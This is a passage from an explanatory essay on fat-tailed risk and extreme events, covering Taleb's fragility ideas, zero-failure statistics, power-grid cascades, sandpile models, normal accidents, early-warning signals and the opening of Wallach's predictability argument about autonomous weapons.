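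Measures of variability are even less stable. Kurtosis, a standard measure of how extreme deviations are, raises each deviation to the fourth power and so gives the largest the most weight. Taleb found that a single day accounted for 79 per cent of the kurtosis in 56 years of data on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and 94 per cent in 46 years of data on silver. If returns had followed a bell curve, the largest day would have contributed less than 1 per cent. An analyst who measured the risk of silver the day before that one would have reached a very different answer.

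One enormous deviation can rule out thin tails, but no number of quiet days can confirm them, because a fat-tailed process also produces quiet days. The Argentine stock market fell so sharply on 12 August 2019 that this single day was enough to change estimates of its tail. Revising those estimates toward a thinner tail would have taken a very long time.

The same reasoning applies to reports of events that supposedly almost never happen. Suppose an analyst is 99.9 per cent sure that a bell curve describes a market and gives a fat-tailed alternative only one chance in 1,000. The market then moves by more than six standard deviations, which has a probability of one in a billion under the bell curve and, say, one in 10,000 under the alternative. The odds are now about 100 to 1 in favour of the fat tail. In August 2007, a financial economist told *The Wall Street Journal* that markets had just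 seen a string of events that would happen once in 10,000 years. Taleb replied that the economist's model was wrong.

### The fourth quadrant

Fat tails make some decisions dangerous but not others. Taleb classifies decisions by the kind of randomness and by the payoff, which is what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose. A payoff is simple if it depends only on whether an event happens, and complex if it also depends on how large the event is.

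| | Simple payoff | Complex payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | A fixed bet on a football match. Statistics work very well. | Pension payments that depend on ordinary lifespans. Statistics work well. |
| Fat tails | A fixed bet on whether a war will start. The most the bettor can lose is the stake. | The damage a war causes. Taleb calls this the fourth quadrant. |

In the fourth quadrant, a small error in estimating the tail causes a large error in the expected loss. Suppose an analyst believes that a is 2 when it is really 1.5. The analyst expects one event in 10,000 to exceed 100 times the minimum size, and expects those events to average 200 times the minimum. In fact, one event in 1,000 exceeds that threshold, and those events average 300 times the minimum. They therefore contribute 15 times as much to the average loss as the analyst calculated.

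Taleb contrasts wine ratings with credit ratings. A buyer who trusts a bad wine rating gets a disappointing bottle, but banks that trusted bad credit ratings on complex securities went bankrupt because their losses grew with the size of the error.

Since nobody can change the distribution, Taleb advises people to change the payoff. For example, an insurer can cap the amount it pays on each policy, which makes the far end of the tail irrelevant to that policy. But Taleb warns that many capped policies together can still produce a loss so large that the caps hardly matter.

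The quadrant also includes cases where the decision-maker doesn't know what kind of tail applies. Taleb puts these under Extremistan as a precaution. This is prudent when a mistake could be ruinous, but it makes the map partly a description of the world and partly a rule for decisions. An organisation that treated every unfamiliar risk this way would find it hard to try anything new.

### What a clean record proves

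Many systems have never had a serious failure. Suppose a machine has completed n runs without failing, and that each run independently has the same probability p of failure. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were higher than that, a record this clean would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on p, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

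After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3 per cent, so the record is compatible with one failure in every 500 runs. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications after keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death can conclude only that the risk is probably below 6 per cent. The paper gives the rule for series of more than 30 operations, because the approximation is rougher for small numbers.

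Proving that a failure rate is very low requires a very long record. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a machine fails less than once in a million runs, its operator needs about 3 million runs without a failure. Taleb similarly estimates that it takes about 3,000 days of data to establish the frequency of an event that happens once every 1,000 days.

The rule can also be too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several probabilities. Suppose ten components have each passed 1,000 independent tests, and the failure of any one stops the machine. Adding the ten bounds gives a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. That is ten times too high, because a combined rate above 0.3 per cent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing ten clean records.

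A more serious problem is that the rule relies on the future being like the past. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, specifies that the trials must be independent and have a constant probability. If a delivery robot has made 3,000 trips in summer without a fall, the rule gives a bound of one fall in 1,000 trips. But if its wheels slip on ice, the risk in January might be one in 20. Another 3,000 summer trips would not have helped, because they would not have measured the risk on ice. New software, new users or an opponent looking for weaknesses can also change the risk.

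Taleb's turkey made this mistake when it took 1,000 safe days as evidence that the day before Thanksgiving would be safe too. The trials in a record may also not be independent. Running 1,000 identical robots on one mild afternoon provides far fewer than 1,000 separate tests of a fault they all share.

Even when its assumptions hold, the rule limits only how often failures happen, not how bad they are. A failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent may be acceptable for a machine that might drop a parcel but not for one that could poison a city's water supply.

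### When fixing small failures removes the warnings

Engineers seldom rely on a clean record alone. They also learn from failures and fix the causes. In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth disputes the expectation that these fixes steadily reduce a system's risk.

Wentworth imagines a fire insurer with monthly revenue of $2.5 million. It faces claims of about $5 million roughly once a year and about $25 million roughly once a decade. In general, claims of about N million dollars arrive every N^1.5 months. After each big fire, the company finds a way to prevent that sort of fire. After a few decades, it has eliminated 95 per cent of fires, including nearly all the yearly and once-a-decade ones. But large fires tend to have different causes from small ones, so the rarest and worst are as likely as before. The company has also lost its "warning bells", the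 fires that were large enough to cause alarm but too small to ruin it.

On Wentworth's figures, the company's expected loss is finite both before and after these improvements, not infinite as he says. Read as a Pareto law, the figures give an exponent of 1.5, and the expected loss is infinite only if the exponent is 1 or less. Monthly claims are at least $1 million and average $3 million, so the company loses money at first. If it then prevents every fire that would cost up to $25 million, larger claims still arrive about once every 125 months and average $75 million, or $0.6 million a month. Fixing problems as they arose has cut the expected loss by 80 per cent and made the company profitable on average.

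A weaker version of the argument still holds after this correction. The improved company is safer than it was, but its record can make it look safer than it is. It has about a 38 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim. During that time, its managers have no bad months to remind them to keep reserves, and the claim that ends the period will cost an average of 30 months of revenue.

Another objection from the essay's readers was that an insurer's losses have a ceiling, because it cannot pay for more buildings than it covers. The largest possible claim, $10 billion if every insured building burned down, would occur roughly once in 83,000 years. Wentworth agreed that the size of most real losses is bounded, but replied that long tails usually cause trouble through the number of different rare failures, any of which may do significant but limited damage. A self-driving car might have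 100 subsystems and fail when six of them interact in an unusual way. Wentworth puts the number of possible combinations at a trillion. Counting each set of six only once gives about 1.2 billion, which is still too many for engineers to fix one at a time.

Another reader answered that failures can be numerous without being likely. That is correct, so counting the combinations is not enough without an estimate of their total probability. A third asked why preventing small fires should remove any warning of a supervolcano, which is unrelated to them.

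The third objection helps to show that Wentworth's problem arises only when small and large failures share some causes but not others. Small failures that have nothing in common with large ones were never warnings, and if both have exactly the same cause, removing it prevents both. For example, several kitchen fires might spread because a building's hydrants have low pressure. If the owner replaces the cookers, the fires stop but the pressure stays low. A later electrical fire could then destroy the building, with no small fires in the meantime to draw attention to the hydrants.

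### Measuring fragility instead of predicting events

Taleb's main answer to the problem of unknown probabilities is that it may still be possible to find out how a system would respond to extreme events. A system is fragile if harm grows faster than the size of the shock. If h(z) is the harm from a shock of size z, then h(nz) > n × h(z) for any n above 1, up to the point where the system breaks.

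Taleb and Douady (2012) argue in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* that anything that has survived for long must suffer disproportionately little damage from small shocks, because they are so much more common than large ones. The Earth, for example, has close to 8,000 earthquakes below magnitude 2 every day, and they are harmless. If the harm from a jump were proportional to its height, 9,000 one-millimetre jumps would hurt a person as much as a nine-metre fall, and pacing around a living room would kill someone within hours.

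Taleb and Douady formally define fragility as the rate at which losses beyond a chosen threshold, such as the point at which a bank fails, grow when the environment becomes more variable. They prove that a system is fragile in this sense when harm grows faster than the size of the shock, so an analyst can look for this acceleration without first estimating the probability of each shock.

Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, turn this into a simple test. The analyst calculates the harm from a chosen shock s, then from one slightly smaller and one slightly larger. The measure is

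H = [h(s − Δ) + h(s + Δ)]/2 − h(s),

where Δ is the size of the change. If H is zero, harm is proportional over that range. When h measures losses, a positive H indicates fragility. (When it measures profits or capital, as in the paper's bank tests, the sign is reversed.)

Suppose two warehouses would each lose £10 million in a flood one metre deep:

| Depth of flood | Loss at warehouse A | Loss at warehouse B |
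|---|---|---|
| 0.8 metres | £8 million | £4 million |
| 1.0 metres | £10 million | £10 million |
| 1.2 metres | £12 million | £28 million |

Warehouse B keeps its most valuable stock on a shelf just over a metre high. A test at exactly one metre shows a £10 million loss for both buildings. But H is zero for A and (4 + 28)/2 − 10 = 6, or £6 million, for B. If the flood is equally likely to be 20 centimetres shallower or deeper than planned, A's average loss remains £10 million and B's rises to £16 million. The owner can see that B needs attention without knowing how often floods occur.

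The result does not require an accurate model of the losses. If the surveyor overstates every figure by half, H is still zero for A and becomes £9 million for B. Taleb and Douady compare this to measuring a child with a faulty ruler, which gives the wrong height but still shows whether the child is growing.

Taleb and his IMF co-authors tried the test on 12 large American banks. An ordinary stress test, which estimates how much capital a bank would lose in one bad scenario, ranked one bank second worst, but that bank came tenth on the measure of fragility to a combined shock. Another bank moved from seventh worst to second worst, so a regulator who looked only at the main scenario would have worried about the wrong bank.

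Size can also cause fragility. In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered a trader's unauthorised positions and sold about $70 billion of share futures in three days, which pushed prices down. Taleb and his co-authors argue that ten sales of $7 billion, spread over weeks or months, would have cost the bank far less in total.

The method cannot reveal a danger that nobody has imagined, because somebody must choose which shock to test. It can also miss a danger that lies outside the range tested. If warehouse B's shelf were two metres high, tests with floods of around one metre might show no acceleration. Taleb and colleagues advise repeating the test with different shocks, and warn analysts never to assume that they know the whole response. They add that the method can fail if the model's error changes direction, for example if the model overstates small losses and understates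 large ones.

Knowing that something is fragile also isn't enough to decide how much to spend on protecting it. A china shop is fragile to meteorites, but a strike is so unlikely that the owner has better uses for the money than a reinforced roof. Choosing between precautions requires at least a rough estimate of how likely different shocks are, and Taleb's method was meant to avoid making such estimates.

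### Where statistics still help

Many risks belong in Mediocristan. A drowning in one swimming pool does not make drownings in other pools more likely, so the annual number of deaths stays fairly stable and past averages are informative. Contagious diseases are different because each case can cause others. For this reason, Taleb objected early in the pandemic when people compared the risk of COVID-19 with the risk of drowning in a pool. The two risks might have been similar for one person at that moment, but only the disease could plausibly have killed 1,000 people in a town suddenly.

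Other risks have fat tails only up to a maximum size. An airliner has a fixed number of seats, and a flood cannot destroy more property than there is on the flood plain. A ceiling always makes the average finite, but the average can still be large. With an exponent of 1.16 and no ceiling, the average event is 7.25 times the minimum. If no event can be more than 1,000 times the minimum, the average falls only to about 4.9 times. A ceiling is most useful when it is low enough for the people exposed to survive an event of that size.

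Estimating the exponent is harder. In 2008, Taleb published more than 40,000 estimates from economic data and put their average error at more than 1, enough to confuse an exponent of 2 with one of 3. Even a smaller error could multiply the expected loss beyond a given threshold by more than ten.

Yet *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* presents some uses of the exponent more favorably. If the data follow a Pareto law, an analyst can estimate a from all the observations and calculate the mean as m × a/(a − 1). This works better than averaging the observations because the exponent carries information about events larger than any in the sample.

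How much better depends on the exponent, because the method is less precise when tails are fatter. The standard error of the estimate is about a/√n. With 100 observations and a true exponent of 2, the estimate will usually fall between 1.6 and 2.4, so the calculated mean will be between about 1.7 and 2.7 times the minimum, which is precise enough for many purposes. With a true exponent of 1.16, the estimate will usually fall between about 0.93 and 1.39, and the calculated mean could be anything from 3.6 times the minimum to infinity.

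**Extreme value theory**, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and other rare extremes, applies a similar idea more generally. Analysts fit a curve to the largest observations, such as all floods above a certain height, and use it to estimate the chance of still larger ones. This avoids the mistake of building a flood barrier only as high as the worst flood on record, which, as Taleb points out, was itself worse than any before it.

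Suppose a river's floods have been measured for 100 years, and that they are independent and come from an unchanging process. The chance that next year's flood will break the record is 1 in 101, whatever the shape of the tail. The tail determines how far a record-breaking flood is likely to exceed the old record. Under a Pareto law with an exponent of 3, it will on average be 1.5 times as large. With an exponent of 1.16, it will on average be more than seven times as large.

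Taleb has been inconsistent about the value of this theory. In 2009, he wrote that it did not solve much of the problem, because its results depend on the same uncertain exponent, and that it had failed completely in the economic crisis of 2008–2009. In 2020, he criticised psychologists for ignoring it and used it himself. The two views are compatible if the theory is useful for correcting the belief that nothing worse than the record can happen, but poor for estimating precisely how much worse events could be.

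Extreme value theory also assumes that the process stays the same, an assumption that failed for air crashes when airlines introduced wide-body aircraft.

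## How complex adaptive systems produce extreme events

Judging whether past extremes are a guide to future ones requires knowing how a system amplifies small disturbances. This can happen in several ways, which differ in how much an observer could notice beforehand.

### Cascades

A cascade is a sequence in which one failure triggers others. Cascades in power grids are well studied. When a transmission line fails, the electricity it carried shifts to other lines. If that overloads one of them, protective equipment disconnects it, and its load shifts too. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) notes that the next component to fail may be far from the previous one. In August 2003, a cascade cut off power to 50 million people across eight American states and two Canadian provinces.

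The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, describe it as a family tree in which each "parent" outage produces a random number of "children". Let R be the average number of children. One initial failure leads to an average of R failures in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

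1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The table assumes that the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for rare events, and that the system never runs out of components.

| R | Average total | Chance that the first failure triggers nothing | Chance of more than 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 1 in 60 |
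| 1 | infinite | 37% | 1 in 40 |

When R rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average number of failures in a cascade grows tenfold, but the chance of more than 1,000 failures grows well over a thousandfold. The most common outcome, a single failure that triggers no others, is almost as common as before. *Super-linear scaling of offsprings at criticality in branching processes* (Saichev and Sornette, 2013) shows that a few extremely rare cascades determine the average near R = 1, so an operator who has seen only a few dozen cascades could easily miss the change.

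At R = 1, each failure causes one more on average. Every cascade still dies out eventually, but the average size is infinite. The chance of exceeding a size x falls in proportion to 1/√x, which is a Pareto tail with an exponent of 0.5. In a real system the average is finite, because only so many components can fail. *Field-theoretic approach to the universality of branching processes* (Garcia-Millan et al., 2018) shows that near this threshold the details of how failures spread hardly matter. To describe the process, it is enough to know its speed and the mean and variance of the number of failures that each failure directly causes. This is why the same mathematics can describe blackouts, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

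Above R = 1, a cascade may keep growing until nothing is left to fail. At R = 1.1, about 82 per cent of cascades still die out, most of them quickly, and the other 18 per cent keep growing. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai* (2020) describes the resulting distribution of sizes as bimodal, with many small cascades, some very large ones and few in between.

Measured values of R can be much lower than 1. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) calculates an R of 0.28 from power line records, which implies an average of 1.4 outages per cascade, including the initial one. Even so, cascading roughly doubled the probability of more than one outage and raised the probability of more than five about tenfold.

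The R of 0.28 is also an average over mostly ordinary days. Dobson and colleagues explain that failures affect one another more strongly when lines are heavily loaded, and that each failure weakens the grid further. R may therefore be much higher on a hot afternoon than its yearly average, and it may rise during a cascade. The basic branching model holds R constant and leaves out the network's layout and the operators' response.

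R can also rise when two systems are connected. Kolt and colleagues give the example of power cuts that cause internet outages, which then cause further power cuts. Suppose each failure in a power grid triggers an average of 0.5 more in the grid and 0.4 in a communications network, and each failure in the communications network triggers 0.5 more there and 0.4 in the grid. If the two networks were separate, a failure in either would lead to an average total of two. Once they are connected, R is 0.9 and the average total is ten. An engineer who examined each network alone would measure 0.5 in both. Qi and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations of a standard test grid, which was closer to the threshold when they counted different kinds of outage together.

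### Self-organised criticality

The branching model does not explain why any system should have an R close to 1. In 1987, the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems move towards that value by themselves. They called this self-organised criticality. A "critical" system is at a tipping point, which an experimenter ordinarily has to reach by carefully adjusting a variable such as temperature.

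*25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of an imaginary sandpile. Each square of a grid has a number that represents the local slope. A computer adds one unit to a random square. If the square's number exceeds 3, the square topples, which means it loses four units and each of its four neighbours gains one. A neighbour that was already at 3 then topples too. Units that fall off the edge of the grid disappear. The computer adds the next unit only after all movement has stopped.

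If the pile starts out flat, the first additions accumulate. As it gets steeper, avalanches grow until they carry as much over the edge as the computer adds. The pile then stays near that steepness, because avalanches are too small to stop it building up when it is shallower and large enough to bring it down when it is steeper. *Self-Organized Branching Processes* shows that in a simplified version of the model, this feedback leads to a branching process with R = 1.

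The average slope in the two-dimensional model is 2.125, well below the threshold of 3, so not every square is about to topple. One grain may do nothing while an identical grain elsewhere sets off an avalanche across the whole pile. A large avalanche can therefore have a small cause, and examining the grain that started it would reveal little about why it grew.

Dobson and colleagues apply the sandpile idea to power grids, which, unlike sandpiles, are adaptive because people respond to what happens. When a grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare and companies save money by carrying more electricity on existing lines. As spare capacity shrinks, blackouts become more common, and engineers upgrade the system in response. In their simulation, these opposing pressures brought the grid close to its critical point.

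Blackout records from North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China approximately follow power laws, which is consistent with this account. If a blackout twice as large is about half as common, large blackouts contribute as much to the total damage as small ones. An analysis that treated failures as statistically independent would have put the risk of large blackouts close to zero.

But a power law is weak evidence for self-organised criticality because other processes also produce power laws. Watkins and colleagues attribute much of the controversy around the theory to people overlooking this. They find no unambiguous evidence for the theory's core claim outside computer models, although they think research is converging in its favour. According to the 2020 study of blackouts, it is also unclear how a grid would bring itself to the critical point. Dobson's economic explanation is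 plausible, but a simulation with economic pressures built in cannot show that they dominate in real grids.

*Sandpile Economics* (2026) models economic shocks as avalanches that spread between sectors, and proves that their sizes match those of a branching process. The proof depends on a rule that no sector can topple twice in the same avalanche, but in a real recession, a manufacturer might cut jobs when its suppliers fail and again when its customers stop buying.

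### Highly optimised tolerance

Unlike sandpiles, power grids and aircraft are designed, and Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that careful design can itself produce fat tails. In their example, a forester wants as many trees as possible left after a spark lands. A fire burns every tree connected to the one it hits, so the forester leaves strips of bare ground as firebreaks. Because firebreaks take up space that could hold trees, the best plan puts most of them where sparks are common. Areas where sparks are rare remain as large, undivided patches, so a spark that does land there causes a large fire.

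On average, this plan works very well. In the simulations, more than 90 per cent of the grid still held trees after a fire. But fire sizes followed a power law even when the spark distribution had a thin tail, because the largest patches of trees were where sparks were least likely to land.

The plan also depends on lightning striking where the forester expected. Suppose 99 per cent of lightning hits a ten-hectare ridge in a forest of 100 hectares. The forester divides the ridge into ten plots of one hectare and leaves the other 90 hectares as a single plot. The average fire burns 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 90, or about 1.9 hectares. If the climate changes and lightning becomes equally likely everywhere, the average rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 90, or about 81 hectares. With eleven equal plots, the average fire would burn about nine hectares in either case.

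A small construction error can be equally serious, since one tree left standing in a firebreak may let a fire cross into the next patch. A random forest doesn't have this weakness because it has no firebreaks, though its fires are larger on average. Carlson and Doyle see the same combination of robustness and fragility in computer networks, which usually survive the loss of a router but are extremely sensitive to software bugs.

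The forest model is deliberately crude, and Carlson and Doyle say it is at best remotely connected with forest management. It also makes large fires much rarer than they are in reality. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) calculate that the chance of a fire larger than x should fall as x to the power −1.5, whereas the measured exponent for real forest fires is about −0.5.

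Newman and colleagues also show that the fat tail results from the forester's objective. A forester who maximises the average number of surviving trees accepts an occasional disaster, while one who gives extra weight to large losses makes the largest patches smaller. In their simulations, this almost eliminated the largest fires but reduced the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with stronger risk aversion. They conjectured that such designs would also cope better with misplaced sparks and faulty firebreaks, because the largest patches are smaller.

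Self-organised criticality and highly optimised tolerance both produce power laws but call for different precautions. No particular square of the sandpile deserves special attention, but an inspector of a designed system can look for the places its designers left unprotected because they expected no trouble there.

### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in large technical systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next with little time or slack for anyone to intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because he considered them inevitable, though they may still be rare.

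His main example is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives a step-by-step account based on Perrow's:

1. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that supplied cooling water.
2. Emergency pumps started automatically, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water could not get through. A repair tag hid the light that would have shown this.
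3. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. Its core continued to produce heat, and the pressure rose.
4. A relief valve opened to let off steam, as designed, but then failed to close. Its indicator light also failed, so the operators thought it had shut.
5. Cooling water escaped through the open valve, and the core partly melted.

The first failures and automatic responses took only seconds. The control room had about 2,000 alarms, and the operators could not tell which instruments to trust. They reduced the flow of emergency cooling water because their readings suggested that the system was too full. They took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that the relief valve was open. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

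Each of these failures was minor and preventable. Perrow saw the essence of the accident as "the interaction of multiple failures that are not in a direct operational sequence". The closed valve would have mattered little if the main pumps had kept running, and the operators could have closed off the leak if they had known about it. Some of the confusion came from safety equipment. Adding a valve and a warning light protects against one failure but creates more untested combinations.

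Coupling determines whether people have time to work out what is happening. A university is complex too, but if two departments book the same lecture hall, somebody can move a class. Reactor operators have only as much time as the physical processes allow.

The Three Mile Island accident was more foreseeable than Perrow's theory suggests, however. In September 1977, the same type of relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also misread the situation and cut back the emergency water. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that an engineer at the reactors' manufacturer had urged the company to send operators new instructions. The company had not done so before the accident, so the operators at Three Mile Island could not have known better.

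### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for long periods without a major accident. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied several of them, including air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers, to find out why. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises the resulting theory of high-reliability organisations. Such organisations put safety first, build in redundancy, train continuously (often with simulations), and encourage staff to look for signs of trouble.

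Perrow argued that tight coupling requires people to follow central instructions without delay, while unexpected interactions require people on the spot to improvise. He doubted that one organisation could do both. High-reliability theorists reply that an organisation can centralise its goals and training while decentralising its decisions. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop a landing.

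Neither theory is easy to test. Proponents of normal accident theory can say that any plant with a clean record has simply not had its accident yet. High-reliability theorists chose organisations because they had good records, and an organisation that has an accident can lose the "high-reliability" label. Without a comparison group of organisations that followed the same practices and failed, it is hard to know how much the practices contributed to the good records.

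Even if accidents are inevitable, the time scale matters. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. Over a 40-year working life, the chance is 0.4 per cent, so its managers could reasonably treat an accident as avoidable. But among 400 such reactors, the chance of at least one accident over the same period is about 80 per cent. High-reliability theory may therefore be more useful to the manager of a plant, and normal accident theory to the government that licenses all of them.

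Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the theories through "practical drift". Staff gradually depart from written procedures because their own methods are quicker and nothing goes wrong. For instance, a control room team might stop confirming routine valve changes with the maintenance team. This does no harm while the teams can work separately. In an emergency they have to act together, and each relies on procedures that the other no longer follows. An organisation can therefore be highly reliable for years and still become vulnerable to a normal accident.

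### How calm can store up risk

Practical drift is one way people adapt to the absence of trouble. In "The Black Swan of Cairo" (2011), Taleb and the political economist Mark Blyth argue that governments often create such calm on purpose, which makes systems more fragile. The article appeared soon after protests ended Hosni Mubarak's 30-year rule in Egypt, which the United States had supported for the sake of stability. They argue that repression hid tensions without resolving them, and they make the same argument about economic policies that prevented small financial failures before the 2008 crisis.

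They also criticise the search for a trigger. Officials asked why intelligence agencies had not predicted the uprising, which Taleb and Blyth compare to blaming a sandpile's collapse on the last grain. They would rather people examined the structure of the pile.

Forest fires are a simple case of stored risk. Suppose each year's growth adds one tonne of fuel per hectare, and a fire burns whatever has accumulated. If fires burn every year, each consumes one tonne per hectare. If firefighters put out every fire for 30 years, the first one they fail to control burns 30 tonnes per hectare. If damage increases with the square of the fuel, that fire does 900 units of damage, compared with a total of 30 for 30 yearly fires.

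Long calm periods can also deprive a system of information. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a problem called bursting, which engineers met in the 1970s and 1980s when they began to use adaptive controllers. These controllers adjust themselves based on how equipment responds to disturbances. During a long stable period, the responses vary too little to keep the controller's estimates accurate, so the estimates slowly drift. The equipment then suddenly begins to oscillate. The oscillation provides new data, the controller corrects its estimates, and stability returns until the next burst.

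The strongest quantitative support comes from simulated power grids. Newman, Carreras and colleagues, in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, found that measures against small blackouts could sometimes make large ones more frequent. Preventing small blackouts can have this effect because it changes the grid's margins. This differs from Wentworth's example of the fire insurer, in which preventing small fires left the danger of the largest ones unchanged but harder to notice.

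This does not always happen. In other simulations by the same team, mitigation reduced blackouts of every size, and the ratio of large to small ones stayed the same. Measles vaccination prevents small outbreaks and also makes large ones less likely, because it lowers the number of people each patient infects. The effect of suppression depends on whether the small disturbances release something that would otherwise build up, or prompt people to keep reserves they would otherwise use. Even the sandpile only partly supports Taleb and Blyth's argument, since most small avalanches just move sand around and only those that reach the edge remove any.

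Egypt is weaker evidence than the simulations. Some repressive governments have lasted for generations, and some open societies have collapsed into civil war. An explanation written a few months after a revolution is also vulnerable to the hindsight that Taleb warns about. To test the argument properly, researchers would have to identify countries with suppressed tensions in advance and compare their outcomes with those of other countries.

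### Dragon-kings

If a large avalanche starts the same way as a small one, there may be nothing distinctive to see beforehand. Bak and Tang concluded in 1989 that there was "virtually no hope for ever making specific predictions" about earthquakes. But their sandpile model is deterministic, as Watkins and colleagues point out. Anyone who knew the slope at every square could calculate exactly what the next grain would do, but nobody has equivalent data for a real fault.

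Didier Sornette, the physicist who worked with Saichev on branching processes, thinks this pessimism does not apply to dragon-kings, extremes too large for the power law that smaller events follow. The word "king" refers to monarchs who were far richer than the distribution of wealth among their subjects would suggest. One of his examples is Paris, which is much bigger than the sizes of other French cities would predict. He argues that dragon-kings often arise from positive feedback, which people may be able to detect as it develops.

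In the branching model, cascades of all sizes follow one power law when R = 1. When R is above 1, runaway cascades form a separate group, far larger than the rest. Nobody can tell which failure will start a runaway cascade, but the rise in R that makes them possible might be visible in advance.

Sornette has applied the idea to financial bubbles. When investors buy because others are buying, prices can grow faster than exponentially. Such growth cannot continue indefinitely, and Sornette fits a curve to the prices to estimate when it will end. In July 2009, he and his colleagues forecast that a bubble in Chinese shares would probably end between 17 and 27 July. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August and lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of the month. They published the forecast before the peak, but one success is weak evidence without a count of the method's false alarms and missed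 crashes.

### Early-warning signals

Ecologists and climate scientists look for a more general sign, **critical slowing down**. As some systems approach a tipping point, they recover more slowly from small disturbances. In a simple model, a fraction φ of each disturbance remains after one time step, and a new random shock arrives at every step. The system's variance is the variance of the shocks multiplied by 1/(1 − φ²), which is 1.3 when φ is 0.5, 5.3 when φ is 0.9 and 50 when φ is 0.99. Slower recovery means a larger φ, so fluctuations should grow and each measurement should resemble the previous one more closely.

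The method has worked in experiments. Over three years, a team led by the ecologist Stephen Carpenter gradually added predatory largemouth bass to a small lake in Michigan until its food web changed. They left a nearby lake undisturbed for comparison. In 2011, the team reported that measurements of algae had shown warning signals more than a year before the change was complete. In a later experiment, members of the team fertilised the same lake until the signals appeared. After they stopped fertilising it, the algal bloom subsided.

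Results from ordinary monitoring are much less encouraging. In 2023, Duncan O'Brien and colleagues tested a range of signals on plankton records from lakes around the world. Most did no better than chance, and a machine-learning method also performed poorly. Few of the abrupt changes in these lakes were the kind of tipping point the theory describes. The experimenters also had the advantage of knowing what was changing and being able to measure often enough.

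Even when a system is approaching a tipping point, the date it will tip can be extremely uncertain. In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen analysed sea-surface temperatures and estimated that the Atlantic Ocean's main overturning circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent range of 2025 to 2095. In 2024, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues examined the uncertainties in such estimates, including gaps in the historical data and the choice of which temperatures to use. Their estimated dates for the same collapse ranged from 2050 to 8065.

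Slowing down also gives no warning of a sudden external shock, such as an earthquake that hits a stable power grid. And fluctuations can increase for harmless reasons, such as more variable weather. The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out in 2012 that researchers who test signals only on systems known to have collapsed will overestimate the signals' accuracy. Such tests leave out stable systems that show the same patterns by chance.

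In human systems, a warning can change the outcome it predicts. If investors believe a forecast that shares will crash next month, they may sell today and cause the crash early. Grid operators who act on a blackout warning can prevent the blackout by reducing the load, which makes the warning look like a false alarm.

Dobson and colleagues suggest a more modest use of foresight, which is to monitor R and keep it low. Small cascades are common enough to provide data, so operators could learn that the danger had increased without waiting for a large blackout. They would not learn when a large blackout would happen or which line would fail first. They would also have to measure R under heavy load, because an average over quiet days could look safe even if the grid was close to the threshold at peak load.

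## The argument that more autonomy makes Black Swans more likely

In April 2016, delegates from 94 states met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. Earlier meetings had concentrated on ethical and legal objections, but Wendell Wallach raised a practical one. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), he told the delegates that such weapons would occasionally behave in ways nobody intended, and so might break the laws of war even when the people who deployed them meant to obey them.

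### Wallach's five causes of failure

For Wallach, a weapon is predictable if it does what people anticipate, within the task its designers had in mind, and brings about the result they intend. Predictability is a matter of degree, since an unexpected event can upset even a very reliable machine. Wallach then describes autonomous systems as complex adaptive systems, which occasionally act unpredictably, have tipping points and can show emergent properties that are hard to explain. Such systems fail for five reasons:

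1. People make errors or are incompetent.
2. The design has flaws or vulnerabilities.
3. A normal accident occurs, although nobody has done anything wrong.
4. People misjudge how likely a rare event is.
5. A Black Swan occurs, which Wallach describes as a rare event with a high impact that nobody had even recognised.

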